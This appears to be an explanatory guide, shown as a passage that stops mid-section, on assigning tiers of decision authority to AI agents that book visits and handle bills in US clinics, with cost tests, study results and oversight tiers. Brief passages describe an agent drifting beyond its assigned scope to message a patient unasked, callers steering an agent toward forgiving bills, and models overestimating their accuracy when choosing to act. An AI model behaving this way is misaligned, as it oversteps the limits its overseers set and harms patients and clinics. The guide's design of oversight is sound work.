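# Tiered decision authority for AI agents in clinic scheduling and billing

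## What scheduling and billing agents do in a clinic

An AI agent in a clinic's front office is a language model connected to software tools that let it change schedules and patient accounts as well as talk. It does the work of a receptionist or biller, such as identifying callers, booking and moving visits, and explaining bills. Every clinic that uses one has to set the agent's decision authority, meaning which changes it may make without asking anyone first. Most of the evidence on how clinics do this comes from the United States, and the insurance practices and laws described below are all American.

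Phone menus and chatbots did some of this work before. They follow a fixed script, and a caller who wants something slightly different usually ends up back at the main menu. *How generative AI voice agents will transform medicine* (Adams, Acosta and Rajpurkar, 2025) describes the newer systems as language models that understand and produce natural speech in real time and compose their replies during the call. It lists billing questions, insurance verification, appointment reminders and rescheduling among the administrative jobs such agents can do.

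### A call to book a visit

Suppose a patient calls about a sore knee, then asks about a bill. The first half of this call is based on how Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes Amazon Connect Health, an agent product it sells to health systems.

The agent first identifies the caller. It asks for a name, a date of birth and perhaps a phone number, and compares the answers with the electronic health record, the clinic's main database of patients. According to AWS's product description, *Amazon Connect Health*, each health system chooses which details a caller must give, and a caller who passes the check once can then complete several tasks in the same conversation. The check changes nothing in the patient's record, but if the agent matches the caller to the wrong patient, the later steps would involve someone else's visit and balance.

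Next the agent checks the patient's insurance and reads the schedule. The insurance check at booking is provisional because patients may switch plans before the visit. Harrop (2026), writing for the Medical Group Management Association (MGMA), recommends a second check close to the visit date.

A gap on the calendar is not always a time the clinic will offer, which makes the schedule harder to read. A clinic usually starts from a template, a repeating pattern for each clinician's week, and divides it by visit type. A visit type is a category such as "new patient" or "follow-up" with a set length and often a list of the clinicians who do it. An open slot is a time the schedule offers for a given visit type. Twenty free minutes may therefore be an open slot for a follow-up but not for a new patient who needs forty.

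Other times look free but are restricted. A block-out is a time closed to ordinary booking, for example for meetings, procedures or urgent visits. A held slot is a time the clinic keeps for one group of patients, such as people just out of the hospital. The clinic often releases it to everyone shortly before the day if nobody in the group has taken it. An override is a booking that breaks a rule of the schedule, such as one made in a block-out or in a slot already filled.

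Other conditions depend on the patient rather than the time. Some specialists and some insurers require a referral from another doctor, so a caller without one can't book a slot even if it is open. In TechTarget's *Are AI agents the key to optimizing online appointment scheduling?*, Maggie Gentry, who directs experience analytics at Community Health Network, calls booking in healthcare "a gated process" that depends on the provider, the specialty and the referral. Online booking pages tend to fail to handle these requirements. TechTarget cites a 2022 survey in which about 70% of patients said they had ended up calling the office even when they tried to book online. Some of the calls that reach a phone agent are therefore about bookings that a simpler tool has already failed to handle.

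Staff often keep many of these rules in their heads. For example, everyone at the desk may know that one doctor won't see new patients on Friday afternoons, even though nobody has recorded it. An agent can't apply such a rule unless somebody writes it down, so Harrop advises practices to tighten their visit types, standardize durations and cut one-off exceptions before they automate. He warns that AI can otherwise scale up inconsistency instead of agreed rules.

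The knee patient picks Thursday at 10:20, and the agent books the visit, the first step in the call that changes a record. Other patients can no longer book that slot, reminders go out, and the patient plans her day around the visit. To move a visit, the agent books a new slot and releases the old one, which is hard to undo once another patient has booked the old slot.

AWS lets health systems choose whether the agent books appointments directly or passes the patient's preferences to staff, who do the booking. Either way, the agent follows the health system's own decision trees for visit types and providers, according to *AWS Expands Amazon Connect Health with Agentic AI for 24/7 Patient Access* (Pennic, 2026). The agent has decision authority over bookings only in the first setting, though callers might hardly notice the difference.

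AWS also sells a function called "information assistance," which answers questions about parking, directions and opening hours from material that the clinic supplies. It cannot change anything for the patient. Wrong answers can still do harm; a wrong address, for example, can make a patient miss her visit. But a changed record leads to further work, all of which staff may have to undo.

### The same call turns to a bill

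Before hanging up, the patient asks why she owes $15. This question falls outside Amazon's product, because AWS lists only verification, appointments, prescriptions, password resets and general information as tasks for callers. An agent that handles billing questions opens the patient's account and tells her how the balance arose.

The account starts with a charge, the clinic's list price for the service. An insurer that has a contract with the clinic has agreed on a lower price, the allowed amount. The clinic removes the difference from the account as a contractual adjustment, which nobody owes. The insurer and the patient split the allowed amount. The patient's share may be a copayment (a fixed sum per visit), a deductible (what the patient pays each year before the plan starts paying for most services) or coinsurance (a percentage of the allowed amount). The figures in this table are illustrative.

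| | Follow-up visit | Minor procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Charge | $240 | $900 |
| Contractual adjustment | −$90 | −$500 |
| Insurer's payment | −$135 | $0 |
| Patient's balance | $15 | $400 |

For the follow-up visit, the plan pays 90% of the $150 allowed amount and the patient owes the remaining 10%. The patient who had the procedure has not met her deductible, so she owes the whole allowed amount of $400.

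The agent needs only permission to read the account to explain these lines. If the caller replies that she cannot pay, or that $15 is too little to bother with, lowering the balance takes more than that permission. The clinic could make a write-off, which removes the amount from the account because the clinic will not collect it. It could also grant a waiver, which forgives an amount the patient owes, such as a copayment or deductible. Either entry lowers the balance in the same way as the contractual adjustment did, so the arithmetic looks the same. But the contractual adjustment follows from a signed contract, and anyone with the insurer's fee schedule can check it, whereas the clinic chooses to give up money when it makes a write-off or grants a waiver.

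An agent's answer to a billing question can itself commit the clinic, which rarely happens with scheduling. If the agent tells a patient she doesn't have to pay a $400 balance, she has good reason to hold the clinic to it, even though nobody has changed her account. A clinic that doesn't let the agent post waivers therefore also has to stop it from promising them.

### Limits that clinics already set

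Clinics already limit what each employee may decide. A receptionist typically books open slots from the first week but asks a lead scheduler or the clinician before booking a patient into blocked time. A biller may clear small balances, sometimes up to a written dollar limit, while larger ones go to a manager. These limits exist partly because of the money or clinical time at stake, and partly because the employee lacks information. The receptionist, for example, does not know why the doctor closed Thursday afternoon. Billing limits also follow a long-standing accounting rule that the person who takes payments should not be able to write off debts.

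Tiers for agents extend this practice by assigning each action one of four levels of authority, from acting alone to leaving the matter entirely to staff. An agent, however, needs explicit limits that a clinic has never had to spell out for people. A receptionist who meets an odd case will usually ask a colleague, even if no rule tells her to. Her mistakes also come one at a time, whereas an agent with a wrong rule repeats the error on every call that fits it, day or night.

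Five actions show how much the stakes vary within one front office:

- Booking an open slot. The clinic has already said that it wants this time filled with this kind of visit.
- Moving a visit. Each step is routine, but the patient gives up a place that she may not get back, and the new date may be too late for the reason she was coming.
- Overriding a block-out. The knee patient wants Thursday at noon, which the doctor has closed for procedures. Somebody closed that time for a reason, and the schedule may not show it.
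- Writing off a $15 balance. The sum is small, and sending statements might cost the clinic more than it would collect.
- Waiving a $400 balance. The sum is larger, and the patient owes it under the terms of her insurance, so the insurer has an interest in the decision too.

Adams and colleagues propose risk classes for voice agents in medicine. They put scheduling and billing together in the lowest class, below preventive outreach and well below medical advice. This ranking is sensible enough as a measure of danger to patients' health, but it is too coarse for a clinic manager because all five actions fall in the same class.

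### How far the agents have spread

Vendors offer agents that can do much more than clinics report using them for. On November 17, 2026, at the HLTH USA conference, AWS announced that Amazon Connect Health could now handle routine inbound calls on its own. Appointment management, previously in preview, became generally available, along with prescription requests, password resets and information assistance. Naji Shafi, who directs healthcare AI at AWS, said customers report that routine matters make up as much as 60% of patient calls (Kayser, 2026, *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do*, *Newsweek*).

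The results that accompanied the announcement concern a much smaller job, verifying patients' identities. An AWS spokesperson told Kayser that at UC San Diego Health the product cuts about one minute from calls that average four minutes and frees roughly 630 staff hours a week, which works out to some 38,000 calls. Temple Health in Philadelphia has used the product since June, also for verification, on thousands of calls a week. Joseph Alfonsi, who runs patient access there, named prescriptions, password resets and information as the next steps, but did not mention booking. These results are good evidence that an agent can identify callers at scale, but they don't measure how often it books the wrong visit.

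Catholic Health, a health system on Long Island, New York, first used its agent on the help desk for its patient portal. About 5,000 people a month called the desk for help with things like passwords and usernames. Each call cost $10, and one caller in ten gave up waiting. Catholic Health aimed for the agent to complete 30% of calls without a person. The agent completed 54% on the first day and later 64%. This account comes from Becker's Hospital Review's summary of a session in which Allyson Collins, the health system's vice president for digital strategy, presented the rollout with the chief medical officer of its vendor, Notable.

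Collins put the savings at $60,000 in the first two months. That is close to $10 for each call the agent completed, so the figure probably leaves out Notable's charges. Catholic Health then moved to two-way text messages about referrals, which are now live in more than 50 specialties and automatically update its health record system. It put an agent on its main patient lines, which take around 600,000 calls a year, only after that. Although Catholic Health is pleased with its agents, it started this one on checking identity and sorting and routing calls, rather than booking.

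Some clinics let agents book appointments. Assort Health (2026), a vendor, lists inbound scheduling and after-hours coverage among the uses its customers reported to KLAS, a firm that surveys buyers of health technology. KLAS spoke to eight people at six organizations, too few to show much about how well the practice works elsewhere.

General surveys of AI use make agents look more common than they are. Harrop (2026) reports an MGMA poll from August in which 83% of 189 medical groups used AI in at least some patient visits. The AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that over 80% of physicians used AI professionally. The physicians mainly used it for documentation and summaries, and software that drafts visit notes cannot move appointments.

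Reported use of agents specifically is far lower. At the end of 2025, KLAS had found only one organization using agentic AI among those it interviewed, according to Pennic's *Why Hospitals Are Choosing Efficiency Over 'Agentic' AI Hype in 2025* (2025). Microsoft, which has a stake in the market, and the Health Management Academy surveyed senior executives at American provider organizations. They found 43% testing agents and 3% using them in live work, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *43% of healthcare leaders piloting agentic AI* (2026). Both findings predate the 2026 product launches, so the share using agents is probably higher now.

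For ordinary medical practices, as opposed to large health systems, the nearest figure comes from an April 2025 MGMA poll, which Harrop cites, in which 19% used a chatbot or virtual assistant to communicate with patients. That figure does not separate agents from chatbots that only answer questions. In June 2026, MGMA (2026) asked 260 practice leaders whether AI had helped them redesign a role or adjust staffing in the past year, and 26% said yes. Several of them had put AI agents on the phones, but MGMA does not say how many, or what those agents are allowed to change.

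## How to sort actions into tiers

Sorting begins with a list of every change the agent could make. Each entry needs a verb, an object and a limit, as in "write off a balance up to $15" or "move a follow-up visit by up to seven days." A clinic that gives its agent authority over "billing" as a whole also lets it issue refunds, grant waivers and change the insurance on file, perhaps without having considered those actions.

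The vendor should know which of the agent's functions can write to the schedule or to patient accounts. A month of changes made by staff will show what else callers ask for. Part of the list might look like this, with illustrative limits:

| Job | Entries |
|---|---|
| Scheduling | Book an open slot up to 90 days ahead; move a visit by up to seven days; cancel a visit at the patient's request; book into a block-out |
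| Billing | Write off a balance up to $15; waive a balance up to $400; set up a payment plan of up to six months; refund an overpayment up to $50; replace the insurance on file |

Promises about bills, such as "tell a patient that a balance is forgiven," belong on the list too, even though they change no record.

Limits also have to hold when the agent repeats an action. An agent that may write off $15 at a time can clear a $60 balance in four steps, so the entry should also cap write-offs per patient and per year.

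How finely to divide the list is a matter of judgment. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) notes that categories that are too coarse cause the software to block safe actions along with dangerous ones, while categories that are too fine are a burden to maintain. A workable rule is to split an entry when some of its cases would get different answers to the questions below. "Move a visit" usually needs splitting, because moving a yearly check-up by two days is very different from delaying a surgical wound check by three weeks.

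Any action not on the list goes to staff. Without that default, an agent can take on related tasks outside its assignment. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a guide for leaders of academic medical centers, calls this scope creep. In its example, an agent authorized to sort incoming messages infers that a test result needs follow-up and drafts a message to the patient that no clinician requested. Nothing has malfunctioned, so nobody gets an error report.

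### Five questions about each action

The clinic then asks the same five questions about every entry:

1. Can staff undo it before anyone comes to harm?
2. Who bears the loss if it is wrong?
3. How soon would someone notice an error?
4. Does a law or a contract require a person to decide?
5. Does the decision depend on facts the agent cannot see?

The first test for sorting an action into a tier is whether staff can undo it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write and test software, lists five properties of an action that should limit how far anyone automates it. It ranks reversibility highest "because reversibility converts an error into a cost." If staff can cancel a wrong booking the same afternoon, the clinic has lost a few minutes.

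Moving an appointment can be hard to reverse even if the scheduling software has an undo button. The patient may already have arranged a day off work, and her old slot may be gone. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that reversibility depends on the tool and on how hard the action is to undo in practice, whoever authorized it. A manager's approval therefore doesn't make the old slot easier to recover.

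Different errors can harm different people. A wrong $15 write-off costs the clinic $15. A wrong override may take an hour of procedures from a doctor and a place from another patient, and a badly timed move harms almost entirely the patient whose appointment was moved. The clinic sees its own losses in its accounts, so it is likely to underestimate the losses to doctors and patients unless it asks about them separately.

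Errors also differ in how long they stay hidden. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* calls the delay between an action and its discovery "the relevant safety variable." Staff will discover a double booking by the morning of the visit at the latest, but they may never discover a wrongly forgiven balance, because a patient who owes less than she should has no reason to call.

*Human intervention and review*, a help page from the AI agent vendor Magical, offers a practical test: "If we catch a mistake within 24 hours, is that fast enough?" It gives scheduling as an example of work that can be reviewed within hours or a day. That seems fast enough for a visit three weeks away but not for one at eight tomorrow morning, so the deadline for checking a booking should depend on the date of the visit.

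The legal question has a yes-or-no answer, and a yes overrides the answers to the other four questions. It matters most for waivers, which American law restricts.

The last question is whether the agent can see the information a decision depends on, and whether someone else can shape that information. An agent can see that the doctor has closed Thursday at noon, but not that she expects the morning's procedure to run over. It can hear a caller say that she can't afford $400, but it can't see her income, and she has a reason to make her case sound strong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* counts exposure to this kind of influence as a separate property, because an adversary who can shape the information behind an action can steer the result. Most callers are honest, but if a phrase reliably got bills forgiven, other callers would soon learn to use it.

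Passing the decision to a person helps only if that person has the fact the agent is missing. For a block-out, that person is the doctor or whoever manages her schedule, since a receptionist who happens to be free knows no more than the agent does.

Typical answers for the five running examples are below. A clinic's own may differ.

| Action | Can staff undo it in time? | Who bears the loss? | When does an error show? | Must a person decide? | What can't the agent see? |
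|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book an open slot | Usually | Clinic, sometimes the patient | By the day of the visit | Rarely | Little |
| Move a visit | Only while the old slot is free | Mostly the patient | Late, or never | Rarely | How long the visit can wait |
| Override a block-out | Yes, if they see it before the day | Doctor and other patients | By the day of the visit | Depends on clinic policy | Why the time is closed |
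| Write off $15 | Yes, at some cost in goodwill | Clinic | Only in an audit | Sometimes | Little |
| Waive $400 | Hard once the patient knows | Clinic and insurer | Only in an audit | Often | The patient's finances |

### The four tiers

The answers place each action in one of four tiers:

- Act alone. The agent makes the change and nobody reviews it individually, though staff audit a sample.
- Act then check. The agent makes the change and staff review it soon afterwards, while they can still undo it.
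- Approve first. The agent prepares the change and waits until a named member of staff accepts it.
- Staff only. The agent passes on the request and neither makes nor proposes the decision.

An agent can act alone on changes whose errors would do little harm and be easy to fix. "Act then check" suits changes that staff can reverse but whose errors might otherwise go unnoticed. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* accepts review afterwards only under three conditions: staff can readily reverse the actions, there are too many to approve one by one, and the clinic has a dependable way of spotting the unusual ones before they do harm. A clinic with nobody free to read the log doesn't meet the last condition, so its agent is in effect acting alone.

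The approve-first tier is for changes that are costly or hard to undo, where a reviewer can judge the case from what the agent sends. Its weakness is that review takes time. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* notes that approving each action is no longer an option when a decision is needed faster than a competent person can review it. A decision needed while a caller is on the line comes close to this. The clinic can often hold the slot and call back, but if the matter can't wait, the agent should transfer the call.

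The staff-only tier covers decisions that the law reserves for a person and those where a proposal from the agent would do more harm than good. Unlike in the approve-first tier, the agent passes the request to staff without a recommendation. A biller who gets a waiver request marked "recommend approval" may simply accept it on a busy day. If she gets only the patient's request and reasons, she has to decide for herself.

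### Earlier scales of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) described a ten-level scale of machine authority in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of how people control unmanned undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. The scale runs from the person doing everything to the computer acting and ignoring the person. The "approve first" tier corresponds to level 5, where the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. The "act then check" tier is close to level 7, where the computer acts and must then inform the person.

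Between them, at level 6, the computer gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses a similar approach for the middle of its three tiers, where the software shows a notice and allows a short time, for example 30 seconds, to cancel. This works if someone is already watching the screen, but staff at a front desk with a line of patients may not see the notice in time. For actions that staff can reverse, a scheduled check afterwards is therefore safer.

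A decision has several parts, which a single scale doesn't distinguish. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four of them: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each to a different degree. For a waiver request, an agent could fetch the bill and payment history and check that the hardship form is complete, while a biller decides whether to grant the waiver.

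Parasuraman and colleagues also judged a design first by its effect on the workload, complacency and skills of the people who work with it, and then by its reliability and the consequences of errors. This order helps a clinic notice a problem that is less obvious than wrong bookings. Receptionists who haven't booked a visit in months will be slow when the agent is down.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates whether an agent may take part in an action from how independently it may carry it out. At the paper's level A1, an agent can draft a proposal but cannot cause any effect itself, and value limits may still apply to what it proposes. A clinic could let its agent prepare waiver requests up to $400 and send anything larger to the billing manager without drafting a proposal.

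*Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) sorts language models into four levels. A model at L0 gives general information, at L1 it organizes records, and at L2 it advises on a particular patient. At L3 it becomes an agent that uses software tools under supervision. It drafts an order, message or referral and queues it for a clinician to review before anything happens.

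The highest level in the survey therefore matches approve first. No level covers acting alone, which Ye and colleagues mention only as a prospect for pre-approved, low-risk steps. This caution makes sense for medical orders, but in a front office it would require staff to approve every routine booking, which would save them very little work. The survey's levels also describe a whole system, whereas a tier applies to one action, so the same agent can book open slots alone and leave waivers to staff.

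### A cost test for approval

Many actions fall in the middle: approval would make them safer, but staff have limited time. A short calculation helps with these. The clinic should require approval when

p × s × L > c

Here p is the chance the agent is wrong, L is the loss from an error, s is the share of errors the reviewer catches, and c is the cost of the review and the delay.

The rule comes from comparing the expected cost of an action with and without approval. Without approval, the clinic expects to lose p × L per action. With approval, it pays c per action and still expects to lose p × (1 − s) × L from errors the reviewer misses. Approval is cheaper when c + p × (1 − s) × L is less than p × L, which simplifies to the rule above.

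Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives an equivalent condition for software that reads invoices and bank statements. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, give the version for a reviewer who never errs, which is to escalate when the chance of being right falls below 1 − c/L. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a similar threshold for one AI agent deciding whether to consult a more capable one.

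A clinic can estimate p by checking a sample of the agent's past actions. For c, *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), on the moderation of online content, multiplies review time by the reviewer's hourly rate. Five minutes at $24 an hour comes to $2, and another $1 for the delay makes c = $3. With s = 0.8, and with all figures illustrative, the test gives:

| Action | p | L | p × s × L | More than $3? |
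|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book an open slot | 2% | $60 | $0.96 | No |
| Override a block-out | 10% | $500 | $40.00 | Yes |
| Write off $15 | 5% | $15 | $0.60 | No |
| Waive $400 | 5% | $400 | $16.00 | Yes |

The table has no row for moving a visit because the loss from a wrong move varies too much. If the agent is wrong 3% of the time, approval is worth $1.20 for a move that could cost $50 and $7.20 for one that could cost $300. This is another reason to split the list's entry for moving a visit.

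The test can also help a clinic set a limit. With the same error rate and the same reviewer, requiring approval for write-offs saves more than it costs once the balance exceeds c ÷ (p × s), or $75. A clinic might still choose a lower limit, for example because it doesn't want callers to learn that it will write off any balance under $75 on request.

If approving an action first would cause more delay and work than it's worth, the clinic still has to choose between "act alone" and "act then check". Checking afterwards is usually less of a burden than approving first because nobody is waiting and staff can review many changes at once. But it only recovers the part of the loss that staff can still reverse.

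The result depends heavily on s. If the biller who reviews waivers accepts nearly everything and catches only 5% of the errors, approval of a $400 waiver is worth 0.05 × 0.05 × $400 = $1, which is less than the $3 it costs. Taken literally, the test then implies that the agent should grant waivers without approval.

The full costs show that this conclusion would be wrong. In the staff-only row, a biller spends 15 minutes on the request and is wrong 2% of the time. These figures are also illustrative.

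| How the clinic decides a $400 waiver | Staff time and delay | Expected loss from remaining errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent acts alone | $0 | $20 | $20 |
| Approve first, reviewer catches 80% | $3 | $4 | $7 |
| Approve first, reviewer catches 5% | $3 | $19 | $22 |
| Staff only | $6 | $8 | $14 |

Dropping the weak approval step saves $2 per request, but the clinic still loses $20. Better review would save $15, and giving the whole decision to staff would save $8. A low s is therefore a reason to fix the review or move the action to staff only, not to trust the agent more, since the agent's error rate is 5% in every case.

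The clinic also has to determine s, because the software setting doesn't show it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) includes a tier in which a person approves every material action, and it places a system in that tier only if the approval log shows that the approvals are substantive.

A clinic could instead let the agent judge when to escalate a decision. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested this approach with eight language models, using records of real decisions such as whether a lender approved a loan or a guest canceled a hotel booking. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. The prompt gave the accuracy of such predictions, so the researchers could find the level at which each model switched from mostly escalating to mostly acting.

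GPT-5-mini switched from escalating to acting on its predictions once they were about 53% accurate, while the smaller GPT-5-nano switched at about 91%. When the prompt left out the accuracy figure, the models' choices implied that they overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the cases tested. Telling a small Qwen model that an error was four times as bad as escalating barely changed its decisions unless it could also reason at length.

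Training worked much better. After DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained the Qwen model to work through the cost calculation step by step, it chose correctly almost every time. Its score fell to about 84% when they withheld the accuracy figure. None of these tasks came from a clinic, and newer models may judge better. But even the trained model needed someone to supply the numbers, so the clinic should estimate p, L and c itself and set the tier in advance.

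### Fixed limits

Some decisions need a fixed limit, a rule that holds whatever the cost test gives. The clearest case is rare but severe harm. Suppose a patient calls to move a visit and mentions that her chest has felt tight since the morning. If the agent misses such an emergency once in 500,000 calls, and the clinic puts the loss at $1 million, having staff review every call is worth $1.60 per call, which is less than $3. If the agent misses one in 100,000, review is worth $8 and the answer flips. (These figures are illustrative.)

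No clinic can measure p that precisely. Lonkar calculates that it takes about 2,995 independent cases without an error to show, with 95% confidence, that an error rate is below one in 1,000. By the same formula, one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 cases. Catholic Health's main patient lines receive that many calls in half a year, but a small practice could need decades. The $1 million is also a guess. A fixed limit avoids both guesses. If the caller mentions any symptom on a list, the agent immediately transfers her to a person, whatever she called about. An approval queue wouldn't work here because she can't wait.

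The test also goes wrong when the loss falls on patients. A clinic that moves a visit three weeks later loses nothing if someone else takes the old slot. If L counts only the clinic's own losses, it is then close to zero, and the test would let the agent move any visit. The clinic can add some of the patient's losses to L, such as a day's pay or a second trip. A late diagnosis is much harder to price, so a limit handles it better. For example, the clinic could bar the agent from moving a visit past the date by which the doctor wanted to see the patient.

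Legal duties don't belong in the calculation either. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes a class of tasks, such as medical sign-off and court decisions, in which a person gives final approval where the governing rules require someone to be answerable. If such a rule applies, the clinic shouldn't let the agent decide just because a fine is unlikely and would be small. The same goes for a promise in the clinic's contract with an insurer.

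Lonkar argues more generally for keeping such limits separate from any average. He proves that with any weighted average of several scores, one system can beat another overall while doing worse on the score that matters most. He proposes pass-or-fail gates for critical errors and uses the average only to rank the systems that pass every gate. In a clinic, then, an excellent record on routine bookings can't qualify an agent to judge whether chest pain is urgent.

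The sorting should therefore start with the fixed limits. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* recommends a similar order for software, in which rules that forbid an action take absolute priority, rules that allow one come next, and everything else goes to a person. A clinic can first mark the decisions that its agent must never make, then apply the five questions and the cost test to the rest. It can lift a fixed limit later if the reason for it disappears, for instance because a law changes, but not just because error rates were low for a month.

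## Scheduling: which bookings and changes an agent may make alone

The scheduling actions below run roughly from least to most harmful when they go wrong, based on the five questions and the cost test.

| Action | Usual tier | What calls for a stricter tier |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm a visit | Act alone | The clinic cancels visits that patients fail to confirm |
| Book an open slot | Act alone | The date is much later than the clinician wanted |
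| Cancel at the patient's request | Act alone | The visit is for mental health care, or follows an operation or a worrying result |
| Move a visit | Act then check | The new date is later than the clinician wanted |
| Fill a canceled slot from the waiting list | Act then check | The clinic has no written order for the list |
| Book a visit that needs a referral | Act then check | The referral is missing, out of date or for another service |
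| Double-book a slot | Approve first | A no-show prediction picks the patient |
| Override a block-out | Approve first | The change would reopen the time for everyone |
| Place a caller who reports symptoms | Staff only | An emergency, which needs an immediate transfer |

Many of these boundaries have a precedent in the Veterans Health Administration's *Outpatient Scheduling Processes and Procedures* (2016), a directive for people who book visits in the very large health system for American military veterans. It set out what a scheduler could settle with the patient and what had to go to a nurse, a clinician or a manager. The agency's *Directives* page lists a newer edition from June 2022, so some of the rules cited below may have changed.

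### Confirming and booking

An agent can confirm visits alone, because confirming a visit only records that the patient still means to come. But if a clinic's software cancels unconfirmed visits, a patient who misses a call can lose her slot, so staff there should approve each cancellation. Similarly, the Veterans Health Administration required schedulers to try to reach a patient twice, by phone and by letter on separate days. If the patient didn't reply to the letter within 14 days, a clinician, rather than the scheduler, decided what happened to the request.

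Booking an open slot is nearly as safe, because the clinic has already offered that time for that kind of visit. The main condition is that the date fits the clinician's instructions. Clinicians in the veterans' system entered a "clinically indicated date" for each return visit, the date on which they thought the patient should come back. A scheduler couldn't change it just because the calendar was full. If the patient wanted to come more than 30 days after it, the scheduler asked the clinician for approval, partly to make sure her medication would last. An agent can easily follow the same rule, since it only has to compare two dates, but the clinician must first have entered the indicated date.

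The directive also banned "blind scheduling," which means booking a time without the patient's agreement. The ban matters more for agents than for people, because a receptionist has little reason to book fifty patients she hasn't spoken to, while a clinic could have an agent fill next month's calendar overnight and text patients their appointment times.

It is harder to establish how often an agent books the right visit. In *Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare*, Hasan, Salman and colleagues (2026) tested CareConnect, a scheduling agent they built on OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024). CareConnect has eight software tools, including ones to search for free slots and to book, move or cancel visits. Each slot carries an identifier tied to one doctor, so the agent can't book one doctor's time under another's name. Software checks every tool call before it reaches the database.

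The researchers filled a database with 30 invented patients and 60 invented clinicians and ran 680 scripted scenarios. To pass, the agent had to use the right tools in the right order with the right details, and then give a suitable reply.

| Scenarios | Passed | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bookings | 145 of 160 | 90.6% |
| Changes and cancellations | 115 of 130 | 88.5% |
| Requests for information | 120 of 130 | 92.3% |
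| Safety cases | 144 of 150 | 96.0% |
| Edge cases, such as no free slots | 100 of 110 | 90.9% |
| All | 624 of 680 | 91.8% |

Some of the failures in the second column end with no booking, which is a nuisance but leaves the calendar unchanged, so the 9% is not the rate of wrong bookings. In 21 of the 56 failures, the caller had conflicting demands, such as wanting a particular doctor on a day when that doctor was full, and the agent ran out of turns before finding an alternative. These callers would presumably try again or ask for a person.

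The more worrying failures could leave a wrong booking in the calendar. In 18 cases, the conversation ran past six turns and the agent lost track of something the caller had said earlier. In another 11, it had trouble with relative dates, such as "next Friday" said on a Thursday. The last six involved rare problems, such as garbled input or two callers competing for the same slot.

Hasan and colleagues also counted individual tool calls, of which 3,283 out of 3,462 were correct. They report that the software checks caught the other 179 before they could change the database. That is plausible for a malformed date or an identifier that doesn't exist, and the claim may be mainly about corrupted data, but these checks can't catch every kind of mistake. Suppose a patient calls on Thursday, October 8, 2026, and asks for next Friday, meaning the 9th, but the agent books the 16th. The slot exists,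 is open, and belongs to the right doctor, so the booking passes every format and consistency check. The researchers could mark such a booking wrong because their script contained the right date, but on a real call only the patient knows which date she meant.

The agent therefore has to read back the weekday, date, time and doctor, and wait for a yes before it makes the booking. "Friday the 16th, a week from tomorrow" is better than "next Friday," because the caller can hear if the date is wrong. Reading back also catches some of the details the agent has lost in a long conversation. A text message afterwards gives the patient a second chance to notice an error, if it repeats the full date.

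None of this shows whether the agent books better than a clinic's receptionists. The paper compares CareConnect, which costs about three cents a call, with a human who completes 85% of calls at $0.75 each. The human figures come from the web pages of two companies that sell phone-answering services, and Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that they are estimates. The speed comparison is weaker still, because the agent's 6.6 seconds covers only its response time, while the receptionist's 180 seconds is the length of a whole call. For a fair baseline, a practice would have to count its own staff's wrong bookings for a few weeks.

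### Canceling and moving

An agent can cancel a visit alone once it has repeated the date and the patient has confirmed it, since a patient who calls to cancel has usually made up her mind. It should offer a new date before the call ends. The lost slot matters less than the chance that she drops out of care without anyone noticing, so the agent should cancel only the visit and leave the referral or the doctor's follow-up order open for staff to see that she is still due.

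In an earlier version of its referral rules, the Veterans Health Administration (2021) let staff close a referral without a clinician's review after a single no-show or cancellation. Staff could close low-risk referrals without trying to rebook. The rules excluded mental health referrals from this permission, presumably because a patient who stops coming may be the one who most needs a call. A clinic can make the same exception and add others, such as checks after surgery or visits about an abnormal test result. The agent would still cancel these appointments at the patient's request, since the patient is entitled to cancel, but a nurse would review the cancellations the same day.

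When the clinic itself has to cancel appointments, for example a whole morning of them because a doctor is ill, the agent can make the phone calls, but a manager should decide which patients to put off. The veterans' system likewise required a service chief or manager to approve a request to cancel a clinic session.

When an agent moves a visit, it has to book the new slot before releasing the old one. Otherwise another caller may take the new slot, leaving the patient with neither. CareConnect did slightly worse on changes than on new bookings, probably because the agent has to find the right existing visit as well as the right new time.

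Moving an appointment usually belongs in the act-then-check tier. The patient has agreed to the new date, so she is unlikely to complain, and she may not know if the delay is bad for her health. Someone who understands why the patients were booked should review the day's moves while the old slots are still likely to be free. A clinic can relax this check for moves that are very unlikely to do harm, such as shifting a yearly check-up by two days. If the new date is later than the one the clinician asked for, the clinician should approve the move before the agent makes it.

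To apply that rule, the agent must keep the original date, which scheduling software doesn't always do. In a memo on scheduling practices, the Department of Veterans Affairs (2010) advised its clinics against an automatic rebooking function because it erased the date the patient had first wanted, so auditors could no longer verify that the patient had been seen within 30 days. The 2016 directive had a milder version of the same problem. When a patient asked for a new appointment, the scheduler recorded a new preferred date, measured the wait from that date and dropped the clinician's original date.

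A seemingly strict limit on how far an agent may move an appointment can fail if the agent doesn't have the date the clinician set. Suppose the agent may move a follow-up by up to seven days, and a patient due six weeks after her operation calls four times, postponing by a week each time. Each move is within the limit, but she ends up four weeks late. The clinic should count the limit from the clinician's date, however many times the patient calls.

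### Waiting lists and referrals

When somebody cancels, the agent can offer the free slot to people on the waiting list. This suits software because a receptionist with a line at the desk may not have time to make six calls for one slot. Deciding who gets the first offer needs care.

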